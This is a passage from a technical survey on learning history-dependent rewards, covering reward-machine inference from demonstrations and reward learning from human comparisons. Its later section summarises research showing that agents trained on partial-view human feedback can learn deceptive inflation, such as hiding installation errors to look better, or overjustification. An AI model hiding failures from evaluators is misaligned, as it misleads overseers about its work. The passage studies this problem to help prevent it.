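where $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during the search. The demonstrations contain thousands of steps, so even similar machines can have extremely different likelihoods. Suppose the new machine's log-likelihood is 3,000 lower. At $T = 100{,}000$, where the coffee search starts, the first factor is 0.97 and the program usually accepts the change. At $T = 300$, where it ends, the factor is about 0.00005.

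Topper and colleagues also use the final temperature to choose the best machine. This gives the prior hundreds of times its usual weight relative to the demonstrations, so the chosen machine may not be the most probable one under their own model. Their method returns a single machine and does not measure how many others fit almost as well.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Topper and colleagues tested the method on the recharging grid, the coffee task and a version of the coffee task with two coffee machines. In the third task, delivering strong coffee earns a reward of 2 and delivering weak coffee earns 1. After inferring a reward machine, the learner computed an optimal policy for it. The table shows average true rewards over 100 episodes.

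| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Learner | Inferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 1,000 episodes of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | Wrongly rewards recharging while wet |
| Coffee | 100 episodes of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 | Correct |
| Two kinds of coffee | 300 episodes of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 | One wrong transition |

The learner beat the expert on both coffee tasks because the simulated expert made random mistakes. An expert that usually fetches strong coffee but sometimes fetches weak coffee still provides evidence that strong coffee is worth more. The learner inferred this and fetched strong coffee every time.

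Inferring a reward from imperfect demonstrations works only if the expert's mistakes resemble the noise in the model, where errors that lose a lot of reward are rare and no error is systematic. If an expert always takes a long route because it doesn't know about a shortcut, the learner may infer that something on the long route is valuable.

The scores also do not reflect errors in the inferred machines, because the learner acted on the same map as the expert. The recharge machine is wrong about wet robots, but the best route on that map has no water on it. In the third task, stepping on a decoration with strong coffee should end the episode, but the inferred machine continues as if the robot now held weak coffee. An optimal agent avoids decorations in either case.

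Topper and colleagues say that their method compares favourably with that of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, but they did not run the earlier method. They calculated that it would take weeks or months, because it has to work out which rules imply which others, and their setting allows millions of machines and therefore trillions of pairs to check. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the method of Topper and colleagues has no guarantee that the demonstrations identify the machine.

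### What behaviour reveals about machine states

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) do give such a guarantee in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*. They call the policy "partially observed" because the expert uses the machine state to choose actions, while the learner sees only the environment state and the events.

The main example is a patrol task on a 4 by 4 grid divided into four rooms, which the expert must visit in the order A, B, C, D. Suppose the expert is in a cell of room A. If it has just started, it wants to go to B. If it has already been to B and wandered back, it wants to go to C. The expert therefore chooses actions in that cell with different probabilities after the histories "A" and "A, B, A". Since its choices depend only on the cell and the machine state, the two histories must lead to different machine states.

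The method collects every pair of histories that it can separate in this way and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical constraints. Each variable represents whether a particular event leads from one machine state to another. The constraints require each event to lead from each machine state to exactly one state, and the two histories in each pair to end in different states. The method starts with one machine state and adds one at a time until a solution exists. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method then finds rewards that make the expert's policy optimal in the product process.

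Different behaviour proves that two machine states are different, but different states can also produce the same behaviour. The method therefore recovers a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that the two machines' optimal policies choose actions with the same probabilities after every history that can occur in the environment. Shehab and colleagues assume that the expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for varied actions, so "optimal" here means optimal for that sum. The bonus makes the policy partly random, so its action probabilities reveal how much better one action is than another.

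The guarantee holds if the learner knows the policy for all histories of up to

$$|S| \times u_{\max}^2$$

steps, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. To see why, imagine running the true machine and the learned one side by side. The environment state and the two machine states can form at most $|S| \times u_{\max}^2$ combinations. A longer history has to repeat a combination, and we can cut out the loop between the two occurrences without changing where the history ends. Any mistake that a long history exposes therefore also shows up in a shorter one.

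For the patrol task, this limit is $16 \times 4^2 = 256$ steps, and there are far too many histories of that length to list. In practice, six steps were enough. The solver found six machines, one for each way of naming the true machine's three non-initial states. When a hallway separated the rooms, the method used histories of nine steps.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities. With real demonstrations, the learner must estimate them from how often the expert chose each action in the same place after the same history. Small differences between these estimates could be due to chance, so the method separates two histories only when their estimates differ by more than chance is likely to explain.

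Suppose there are four actions and we accept a 5% risk of error for each comparison. If the expert goes left 75% of the time and down 25% after one history, and the reverse after the other, the method's formula requires about 50 visits with each history to separate them. If the split is 55% to 45% and the reverse, it requires nearly 1,300. Some false separations still occur, so the solver may break a few of these constraints if it cannot satisfy them all.

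Shehab and colleagues tested this on a task with three coloured blocks, in which the expert must build three arrangements in order. With 1,000 demonstrations of 20 steps each, 24 machines fitted the data. With 5,000 demonstrations, four did, and with 100,000 there were still four. With a million, only two were left, and both were the true machine under different sets of names.

They also applied the method to mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. From 200 recordings of thirsty mice, each 22 steps long, it inferred a machine with two states, one for before the mouse has found water and one for after. These states make sense for a thirsty mouse, but the inferred rewards explain little of the detailed behaviour. The distance between the policy they predict and the one estimated from the recordings was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a completely random policy.

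### Inference without named events

The methods above all need a labelling function. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, a 2026 paper by the same three researchers, removes this requirement. The learner receives only the sequence of environment states and the expert's action probabilities, so the solver has to determine both which event each cell represents and how the machine responds to it.

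On the patrol grid, the method correctly identified the machine's transitions and which cells belong to the same room. It found 36 solutions, which differ only in the names of the machine states and events. But histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million separated pairs, which took up about 25 gigabytes.

The active version chooses which histories to examine. It starts with all the machines that fit the short histories, then looks for two longer paths that end in the same cell but lead to the same machine state in some of these machines and to different states in others, ideally with an even split. The learner then looks up the expert's action probabilities after each path. If they differ, it can rule out the machines in which both paths lead to the same state. If they are the same, it cannot rule out any machines.

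This version needed only 292,000 separated pairs for the patrol task and took about half as long in total. When it compared 200 candidate machines at a time, it found the right answer in 29 of 30 trials by a depth of 13 steps. Choosing paths at random still left 378 candidates on average.

The method no longer needs rewards, machine states, events or a labelling function. It still needs a limit on the number of machine states and, more importantly, the expert's exact action probabilities after any history it queries. To provide these probabilities, a human demonstrator would have to follow each chosen path many times. The tests used small grids and simulated experts, and the researchers describe the work as a foundation rather than a complete practical solution.

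### Different rewards, same behaviour

As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, several reward functions can have the same optimal policy, so demonstrations alone cannot identify the reward. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as doubling every reward, which changes no optimal policy. Topper and colleagues use a model in which doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$, so a careful expert with weak preferences can behave exactly like a careless one with strong preferences. They avoid the problem by fixing $\alpha$ and the possible rewards in advance.

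Other ambiguities matter when the agent moves to a new environment. The recharging grid provides a clear pair. One reward machine gives a point for recharging at any time, and the other gives it only if the robot is dry. On the original map, the best route is dry, so both machines recommend it. The following situations would separate them, provided that the towel is not already on the robot's way:

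| Situation | Recharging always earns a point | Only a dry robot earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route is dry | Go straight to the station | Go straight to the station |
| Robot starts wet | Go straight to the station | Go to the towel first |
| Shortest route crosses water | Walk through the water | Go around it, or dry off afterwards |

A new map or starting condition can therefore be more informative than thousands more demonstrations on the old map. Testing on only one map is also risky for Markovian rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned a reward that made an agent avoid lava and recharge, but when they removed one recharging station, the same reward led the agent through the lava.

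Sometimes the environment can produce the informative history but the expert rarely does. In a second block task from Shehab and colleagues, the expert must build two arrangements in order and avoid a bad one. Once it builds the bad one, it can earn no more reward. Even a million demonstrations did not rule out a machine that ignores the bad arrangement once the first has been built. To rule it out, the learner would have to see the expert build the first arrangement, then the bad one, and then the first again. If the expert then acts at random instead of working towards the second arrangement, the bad one must have mattered. But the expert also acts at random right after building the bad arrangement, so it seldom rebuilds the first.

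In the same task, success earns a reward of 1 at every later step, while failure earns nothing. The expert acts at random after either outcome because its actions can no longer change its reward, so the method merges the two machine states. The merged machine is still consistent with the expert's preference for success if, for example, it gives a reward of 100 on reaching success, which equals the discounted total of 1 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$. No amount of data from this environment could distinguish the merged machine from the original.

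Behaviour can also depend on history for reasons unrelated to the reward. In the Cookie domain, an expert in the hallway goes to the orange room before pressing the button and to the green or blue room afterwards. Shehab and colleagues' reasoning implies that these histories must lead to different machine states, and the full set of comparisons would give the four-state machine. Yet one state is enough to reproduce the rewards, and the others only reflect what the expert cannot see. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* mentions that memory can come from either the reward or partial observability, but deals only with tasks in which the expert sees the full state. A version of the Cookie domain with glass walls would help to distinguish the two sources, because an expert that can see the cookie would not need to remember anything.

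## Can a history-dependent reward be learned from judgements of whole episodes?

Judging behaviour usually takes less skill than demonstrating it. An evaluator can rate what a robot did or pick the better of two attempts, and a learner can fit a reward function to these judgements. But each judgement covers many steps, so the learner has to work out which steps affected it, and whether a step counted only because of something that happened earlier.

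### Adding up the steps

Most methods ask people to compare two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour. They use the Bradley–Terry model to turn rewards into choices. If $\hat r$ is the learned reward, the probability that the evaluator chooses segment $\sigma^1$ over segment $\sigma^0$ is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t)}.$$

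If the segments' rewards add up to 2 and 1, the evaluator should choose the better one 73% of the time. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If people give ratings instead, training reduces the squared difference between each rating and the sum of the episode's rewards. In both cases, the agent then learns a policy for $\hat r$ in the usual way.

The formula assumes that the evaluator values each step separately and adds up the values, which is not true in the coffee task. Suppose the robot starts in cell (4,6) and takes six steps, and reaching the office does not end the episode. On one walk, it goes left to the coffee machine and back, then down to the office and back up. On the other, it visits the office first and the coffee machine second. Both walks consist of the same six moves from the same cells, so every Markovian reward gives them the same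 total. The formula therefore predicts that the evaluator will choose each walk half the time, but a person who wants coffee will always choose the first, and collecting more comparisons cannot correct this error.

### An episode as a bag with one label

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let the evaluator's view of a step depend on a hidden state $h$ that builds up during the episode:

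$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

Here $G$ is the evaluator's rating of the whole episode. The hidden state serves the same purpose as the state of a reward machine, but it is a list of real numbers, and nobody has to name any events. It can represent a fact about the world, such as whether the agent has a key, or about the evaluator, such as their mood.

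The learner sees only $G$, and has to infer $R$, $\delta$ and the starting value of $h$. Early and colleagues recognised this as multiple-instance learning, in which a learner receives bags of items with one label per bag and tries to label the items. The bag is the episode, the items are its steps, and the label is the rating. They compared four neural networks:

- A memoryless network predicts a reward for each step separately and adds them up.
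- A final-state network reads the episode with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and predicts the rating from its last hidden state. The reward for a step is the change in the predicted rating when the network reads that step.
- A step-by-step network predicts a reward from the LSTM's hidden state at each step and adds these rewards up.
- A skip-connection network does the same but also passes the current step directly to the part that predicts the reward, so the hidden state only has to store the past.

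In four of the five tasks, the agent spends 100 steps looking for treasure in a square, and the networks receive only its position and actions. The fifth is a version of Lunar Lander, in which the agent controls a simulated spacecraft. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted ratings, with the Lunar Lander figures on a different scale.

| Task | Rule that depends on history | Memoryless | Final-state | Step-by-step | Skip-connection |
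|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Treasure costs 1 per step until step 50, then earns 1 | 130.8 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Moving | The treasure slides from side to side | 22.2 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| Key | Treasure earns nothing until the agent has a key | 7.8 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Charger | Treasure earns more after a longer stay at a charger | 7.8 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Lunar Lander | Stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover | 2.3 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 0.50 |

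Predicting an episode's total reward is easier than identifying which steps produced it. On Timer, the final-state network's error for individual rewards was 101.8, while even the memoryless network's was 0.22. The skip-connection network had the lowest error for individual rewards on all five tasks, although on Lunar Lander its error was only slightly lower than the memoryless network's.

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave each agent the network's hidden state as memory, much as the machine state serves as memory in a product process. Agents using the skip-connection network came closest in performance to agents given the true reward and the true hidden state, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. Agents given the true reward but no hidden state did poorly.

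A program calculated every rating in these experiments exactly from the true reward, which gives the learner far more information than a person's rough score would. In all but one case, Early and colleagues had to randomly swap at least 30% of the labels between episodes before the skip-connection network did as badly as the memoryless one with perfect labels. They also knew in advance that two numbers were enough to represent the hidden state, and chose training episodes with a wide range of outcomes.

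A network trained only to predict ratings has the same limitation as a reward machine trained only to reproduce rewards. In the Cookie domain, the network may not record the button press.

### Transformers and human comparisons

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used real human comparisons. A transformer is a neural network that can relate any step in a sequence to any other. Theirs replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula with

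$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t).$$

The reward for a step depends on the segment up to that point. The weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, so a striking moment can count for more than a dull one. In a maze task, the learned weights peaked when the simulated four-legged robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

The researchers themselves made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. The table shows average scores for agents trained on rewards learned from these comparisons. The recurrent model is an LSTM adapted from Early and colleagues' work.

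| Tasks | Memoryless reward | Recurrent reward | Transformer reward | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Four hopping and walking tasks | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Four robot-arm tasks | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Later results make the transformer's advantage look less secure, because it depends heavily on tuning and on the rest of the system. In *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023), a more carefully tuned memoryless reward, trained on the same human comparisons, beat the transformer's published scores on five of the eight tasks outside the mazes. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected new comparisons from about 100 crowdworkers. On the same four mazes and with the same learning algorithm for the agent, the memoryless reward averaged 51.7 and the transformer 51.1. With a different algorithm, the transformer led 71.8 to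 51.9 on a set of running, hopping and walking tasks.

Unsurprisingly, memoryless rewards can do well here, because the benchmarks' own rewards are Markovian. Where the transformer does help, the reason may be that it models how people judge, rather than that the task needs memory. Kim and colleagues' best test of history dependence is a hopping robot that has to do two backflips in one jump, because its current pose does not show how many times it has already rotated. With 300 human comparisons, the robot learned the double backflip from the transformer's reward but not from a memoryless one. They show this in images and videos, without scores.

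Kim and colleagues' agents also differ from Early and colleagues' in having no memory, even though their rewards depend on history. They choose actions from the current state alone, which would not be enough for the coffee task. Their training also leaves out the weights $w_t$, so they maximise a different sum from the one that explained the evaluators' choices.

### Comparisons made by an automaton

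Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, replace the evaluator with a finite automaton that describes the task. In their Dungeon Quest gridworld, for example, the agent has to collect a key, a sword from a locked chest, and a shield before it can defeat a dragon. A program scores each episode $\tau$ by

$$\text{score}(\tau) = w_s N_s(\tau) - w_d\, d(\tau),$$

where $N_s$ is the number of subgoals the agent completed in the right order and $d$ is its final distance from the next one. The weight $w_s$ is much larger than $w_d$. With weights of 100 and 1, an agent that completes two subgoals and stops five squares from the third scores 195. An agent that completes one and stops next to the second scores 99. The program uses the scores only to decide which episode is better. An alternative score adds up values for the automaton's transitions that another agent learned in a simpler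 environment.

The learner fits a reward $\hat r((s,q),a)$, where $q$ is the automaton's state. For each pair, it tries to make the better episode's discounted total $\hat R$ exceed the other's by a margin $m$, by minimising

$$\max\bigl(0,\ m - [\hat R(\tau_{\text{better}}) - \hat R(\tau_{\text{worse}})]\bigr).$$

In the static version, the agent acts at random, the program ranks the resulting episodes, and the learner fits the reward once. The agent then learns a policy for that reward. In the dynamic version, the program also ranks episodes from the improved policy, and the cycle repeats until performance is stable. Repeating the cycle should matter most for long tasks, because an agent that acts at random may never get far enough to produce useful comparisons about the last subgoals.

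Alinejad and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's true return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The theorem assumes that:

- whenever the program ranks one episode above another, its true return is higher by at least a fixed amount;
- some reward on pairs of environment state and automaton state can reproduce the true ranking;
- training brings the learned return within a small error of the true return for most episodes;
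- the agent tries every action in every such pair infinitely often.

The third assumption matters most, and rankings alone cannot justify it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate why with a gamble. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one either wins 11 or loses 10, with equal probability. The risky action is better on average. If the prize were 9, the safe action would be better, but the ranking of the three outcomes would be the same. A learner given only error-free rankings cannot distinguish the two cases.

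The scoring rule can also violate the first assumption. If the true reward is for finishing the task, two unfinished episodes both receive no reward, but the program still gives a higher rank to the one that ended closer to the next subgoal.

The main tests used four gridworlds, from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 cells, and measured reward relative to the total number of steps taken. The dynamic version eventually learned most efficiently in two. In the other two, both versions were competitive and often beat the alternatives, which included a handwritten reward and a reward machine that gave 1 point for each transition towards the goal. But the scoring rule uses the distance to the next subgoal, and neither of these two does. This extra guidance could explain some of the advantage, so the results do not show that learning from comparisons is better than writing the reward directly.

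The experiments also reveal little about learning from people, who get tired and contradict themselves. The automaton does neither, and it already contains the rule that a learner would have to infer from human judgements. Because the learned reward receives the automaton's state as an input, the learner only has to assign numbers to situations the automaton already distinguishes, without discovering which past events matter. A designer with the same automaton could instead attach a reward to its accepting state, as in the coffee machine. The experiments do show that comparisons from an ideal evaluator can train an agent, which is useful to know before asking real people.

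Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, study the reverse problem of recovering an automaton from comparisons. Their method, REMAP, adapts L* by filling the observation table with unknowns instead of rewards. If a teacher ranks "coffee, office" above "office, coffee", and ranks "office, coffee" equal to "coffee", the learner knows that the entry for "coffee, office" is larger than the other two, which are equal. A constraint solver then finds numbers that satisfy these constraints.

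REMAP finds the smallest correct machine with a manageable number of queries. It needs a list of the possible outputs and a teacher who is perfectly consistent, corrects wrong hypotheses and gives the right value for each counterexample. The teacher must also compare the machine's outputs at the end of each sequence, rather than the sequences as a whole. Hsiung and colleagues tested the method with simulated teachers, so how human inconsistency would affect it is an open question.

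### What does a judgement of a short segment measure?

If people judge segments by adding up rewards, nothing before or after a segment should affect their choice. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. When actions have predictable results, their measure is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Bigl[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Bigr],$$

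where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$. Regret is the return that the agent lost during the segment by acting badly. The probability of choosing a segment follows the same formula as before, with minus the regret in place of the summed reward.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal. A segment of two steps towards the goal has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$, and a segment of two steps away from it has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The rewards add up to −2 in both segments, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the segment towards the goal 98% of the time.

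Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared short drives by a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. The regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model 0.62, while guessing gives 0.69. This means the typical probability assigned to the choice a person made was about 57% for the regret model, 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing. The regret model fits better, but most of the variation remains unexplained. It also led to near-optimal policies more often with small sets of choices, although both models always did so with large sets.

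The regret model assumes that people know which actions are best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The person therefore approves of moving left. A learner that uses regret and knows the real map will infer that the left edge itself is valuable.

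Marklund and Van Roy instead score a segment by $\sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}})$, where $V$ is the reward the person expects after the segment ends, whether or not that expectation is correct. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ separately, so it can attribute a mistaken expectation to $V$ rather than to $r$. They prove that, under their assumptions, the recovered $r$ reflects the person's real goals. If $V$ is correct, this score and regret rank any two segments that start in the same state in the same order.

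### A segment cut off from its history

Both alternatives still assume a Markovian reward, so a state has the same value however the agent reached it. In the coffee task with $\gamma = 0.9$, moving down from cell (4,6) has zero regret if the robot has coffee and a regret of $0.729 - 0.590 = 0.139$ if it doesn't. A clip that starts in (4,6) and doesn't show the cup looks the same in both cases.

The evaluator then has to guess whether the robot has coffee. If they assume it probably does, the learner will infer that going to the office is good in itself, and the agent may skip the coffee machine. A better formula for the choice cannot restore this information, because neither the evaluator nor the learner has it.

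The same problem can arise after training. Kim and colleagues' transformer and *PrefMMT* (2024), a later transformer model, both calculate each reward from a fixed number of recent steps. If the robot fetched its coffee before those steps, neither model can take that into account. Hejna and Sadigh's improved memoryless reward benefited from training on smaller pieces of the segments that people had judged, which loses history in a similar way. They note that this is unsuitable for history-dependent rewards, because a piece can leave out earlier steps that affect the reward.

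Showing every episode from the start avoids the problem but takes more of the evaluator's time. A single verdict on a long episode also gives little guidance about individual steps. A caption such as "the robot is carrying coffee" would be quicker, but somebody would have to know in advance that coffee matters.

Another option is to show the whole episode and ask for judgements along the way. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of feedback from evaluators whose internal states change, and includes reward machines as a special case. It proves that a learner can avoid some of the exponential growth that comes from treating every history as a separate state, although the learner may still need many episodes if the possible reward rules are complicated.

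One of their examples is a combination lock that clicks after each digit, but only if all the digits so far are correct. With six digits and ten options for each, a learner that finds out only at the end whether the lock has opened may need a million attempts, but 60 are enough if the clicks are reliable. Each click is a judgement of the whole combination so far, so someone who saw only the third digit being set could not say whether the lock should click.

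## Can an agent influence the judgements from which its reward is learned?

An evaluator who sees only part of an episode has to guess the rest, and training on those guesses can favour behaviour that looks better than it is. If the agent acts while the learner is still working out the reward, its actions also determine what evidence the learner receives.

### When the evaluator has to guess

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an agent that sees the full state and an evaluator who does not. The evaluator receives a sequence of observations $\vec o$ and forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$, which is the probability they give to each sequence of states $\vec s$ that might lie behind it. Unlike an agent's ideal belief state, this belief can be wrong. The evaluator then chooses between episodes according to the Bradley–Terry formula from the last section,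 but with the return they expect,

$$(B \cdot G)(\vec o) = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s),$$

in place of the true return $G$.

An ordinary learner does not allow for this, and credits each judgement to what the agent actually did. Suppose every state always produces the same observation, and write $\vec O(\vec s)$ for the observations that $\vec s$ produces. With unlimited comparisons, the learner then recovers

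$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = (B \cdot G)(\vec O(\vec s))$$

up to a constant. Training on this return maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ under the policy $\pi$, instead of $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$. In other words, it maximises how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each episode. The overestimation error is $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and the underestimation error is $\max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ be their averages under a policy. Compared with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a policy $\pi$ shows:

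- deceptive inflation if $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$;
- overjustification if $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better and the evaluator overrates it more. In overjustification, the agent corrects the evaluator's unfairly low opinion of it but does worse work as a result. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much they did last week, which leaves no time to plan the next week.

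Their main theorem assumes deterministic observations. Let $\pi^*$ be a truly optimal policy that does not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but is not truly optimal. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The reason is that

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

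for every policy. Since $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ and is actually worse, the left-hand side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. Either $\bar E^+$ must have gone up, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar E^-$ must have gone down, which is overjustification.

The theorem does not give the size of the loss. The definition of deceptive inflation also does not refer to intentions, so an agent can meet it without knowing that the evaluator exists.

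### An installation with hidden errors

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The reward is 1 for installing the drivers, 10 for installing CUDA, and −5 for a failed attempt at CUDA. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off, and the reward for a failure hidden this way is −6 in the version used here.

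The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows the drivers and nothing else, the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. The evaluator assigns probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ to a hidden failure, so it values this log at $1 - 6p_{\text{hide}}$. The table shows the returns in two settings. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.5$. In the second, it installs successfully one time in ten and $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.9$.

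| After installing the drivers | First setting: true return | First setting: how it looks | Second setting: true return | Second setting: how it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first setting, the agent should log its errors, but hiding them looks better to the evaluator. Training therefore produces deceptive inflation, and the overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5.

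In the second setting, installing CUDA is not worth attempting. But an agent that stops after installing the drivers looks as if it is hiding a failure, so training favours attempting the CUDA installation with all errors visible, even though it will probably fail. The result is overjustification, in which the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 but the true return also falls, from 1 to −2.5.

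Hiding errors looks better than logging them as long as the ambiguous log looks better than an admitted failure, which requires $1 - 6p_{\text{hide}} > -4$, or $p_{\text{hide}} < 5/6$. An evaluator more suspicious than this therefore stops the agent from hiding errors. But in the second setting, however suspicious the evaluator is, stopping looks worse than trying CUDA with the errors hidden, so ordinary training can never find the right policy.

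The evaluator's mistake comes from not knowing what the agent tends to do. If they knew in the first setting that the agent always tried CUDA and hid its errors, they would read every drivers-only log as a failure. They would then value the policy at 3, its true return. Lang and colleagues show that this holds in general for an evaluator who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

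Trust can also mislead the evaluator. In a second example, the NumPy package shows no message when it installs successfully. If the evaluator is 90% sure that no message means the installation succeeded, the trained agent doesn't install NumPy.

### Can the learner allow for what the evaluator missed?

A learner that knows the belief $B$ can look for a return function $G$ that explains the choices through $B \cdot G$. This corrects the model of the evaluator, but it may not identify $G$. Two return functions predict the same choices if their difference has an average of zero, under the evaluator's belief, for every sequence of observations. Lang and colleagues call the set of such differences the ambiguity and write it as

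$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ turns a reward for each state into a return for each episode. The choices determine the true return up to a constant exactly when this set contains only zero.

In the CUDA example, the evaluator's comparisons leave the reward ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks both are equally likely. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but a reward of −10 for ordinary success and 30 for success with the messages off has the same average. This false reward predicts every choice as well as the true one does, so more comparisons cannot rule it out. An agent trained on it would switch the messages off.

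In the NumPy example, there is no ambiguity about the returns, even though two episodes produce the same log. Stopping after the first package, Python, looks the same as silently installing NumPy too, so the learner can infer only an average of those two returns from the evaluator's choices about that log. But it can calculate the return for stopping from three episodes with unambiguous logs. It takes the return for installing Python and then failing to install NumPy, subtracts the return for only failing to install NumPy, and adds the return for doing nothing.

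This calculation works because each state has the same reward in every episode. If the reward can depend on history in any way, the restriction to $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ no longer applies and the ambiguity is the whole of $\ker B$. With deterministic observations, $\ker B$ contains nonzero elements whenever two histories look the same to the evaluator, because there are then more histories than observation sequences. A learner of history-dependent rewards would need some other restriction, such as a limit on the number of machine states.

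Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four settings, two from each example, and gave the learner the exact choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training missed the optimal policy in all four settings, while the corrected version found it in all but one of the CUDA settings. Their theory predicts ambiguity in both CUDA settings, and they attribute the success in the other one to luck. They also give an example in which some of the return functions that fit the choices lead to worse policies than using no correction.

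In practice, nobody would know $B$ exactly. If there is no ambiguity and the assumed belief differs from the true one by at most a small amount $\rho$, the learned return $\tilde G$ satisfies

$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho \, \|G\| \, Q,$$

where $Q$ depends only on $B$. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to $\rho$. But $Q$ can be very large if the evaluator can barely distinguish some of the possible returns.

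### Beliefs about features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that people think in terms of a few features, and rate an episode by adding up the features they believe it has, each weighted by how much they like it. This seems more realistic than assuming that they assign a probability to every possible sequence of states.

Suppose an evaluator of the coffee robot cares about deliveries and broken decorations. They rate one clip 1.8 when they are 90% sure of a delivery and see no damage, so a delivery is worth 2. They rate another clip −2 when they are 50% sure of a delivery and certain that a decoration broke, so a broken decoration is worth −3. The learner could not have found the second value if no clip had made the evaluator suspect damage. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the available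 clips linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur.

The learner can use a richer model in place of the evaluator's exact list of features, as long as that model leaves no ambiguity and can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but they have not tested this.

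Beliefs about the agent's abilities matter as well. Knox and colleagues' regret model, for example, assumes that evaluators judge a segment as if the agent will act optimally afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which the researchers changed people's beliefs about what an agent could do, and their preferences changed too. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's judgements.)

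### Showing the evaluator more

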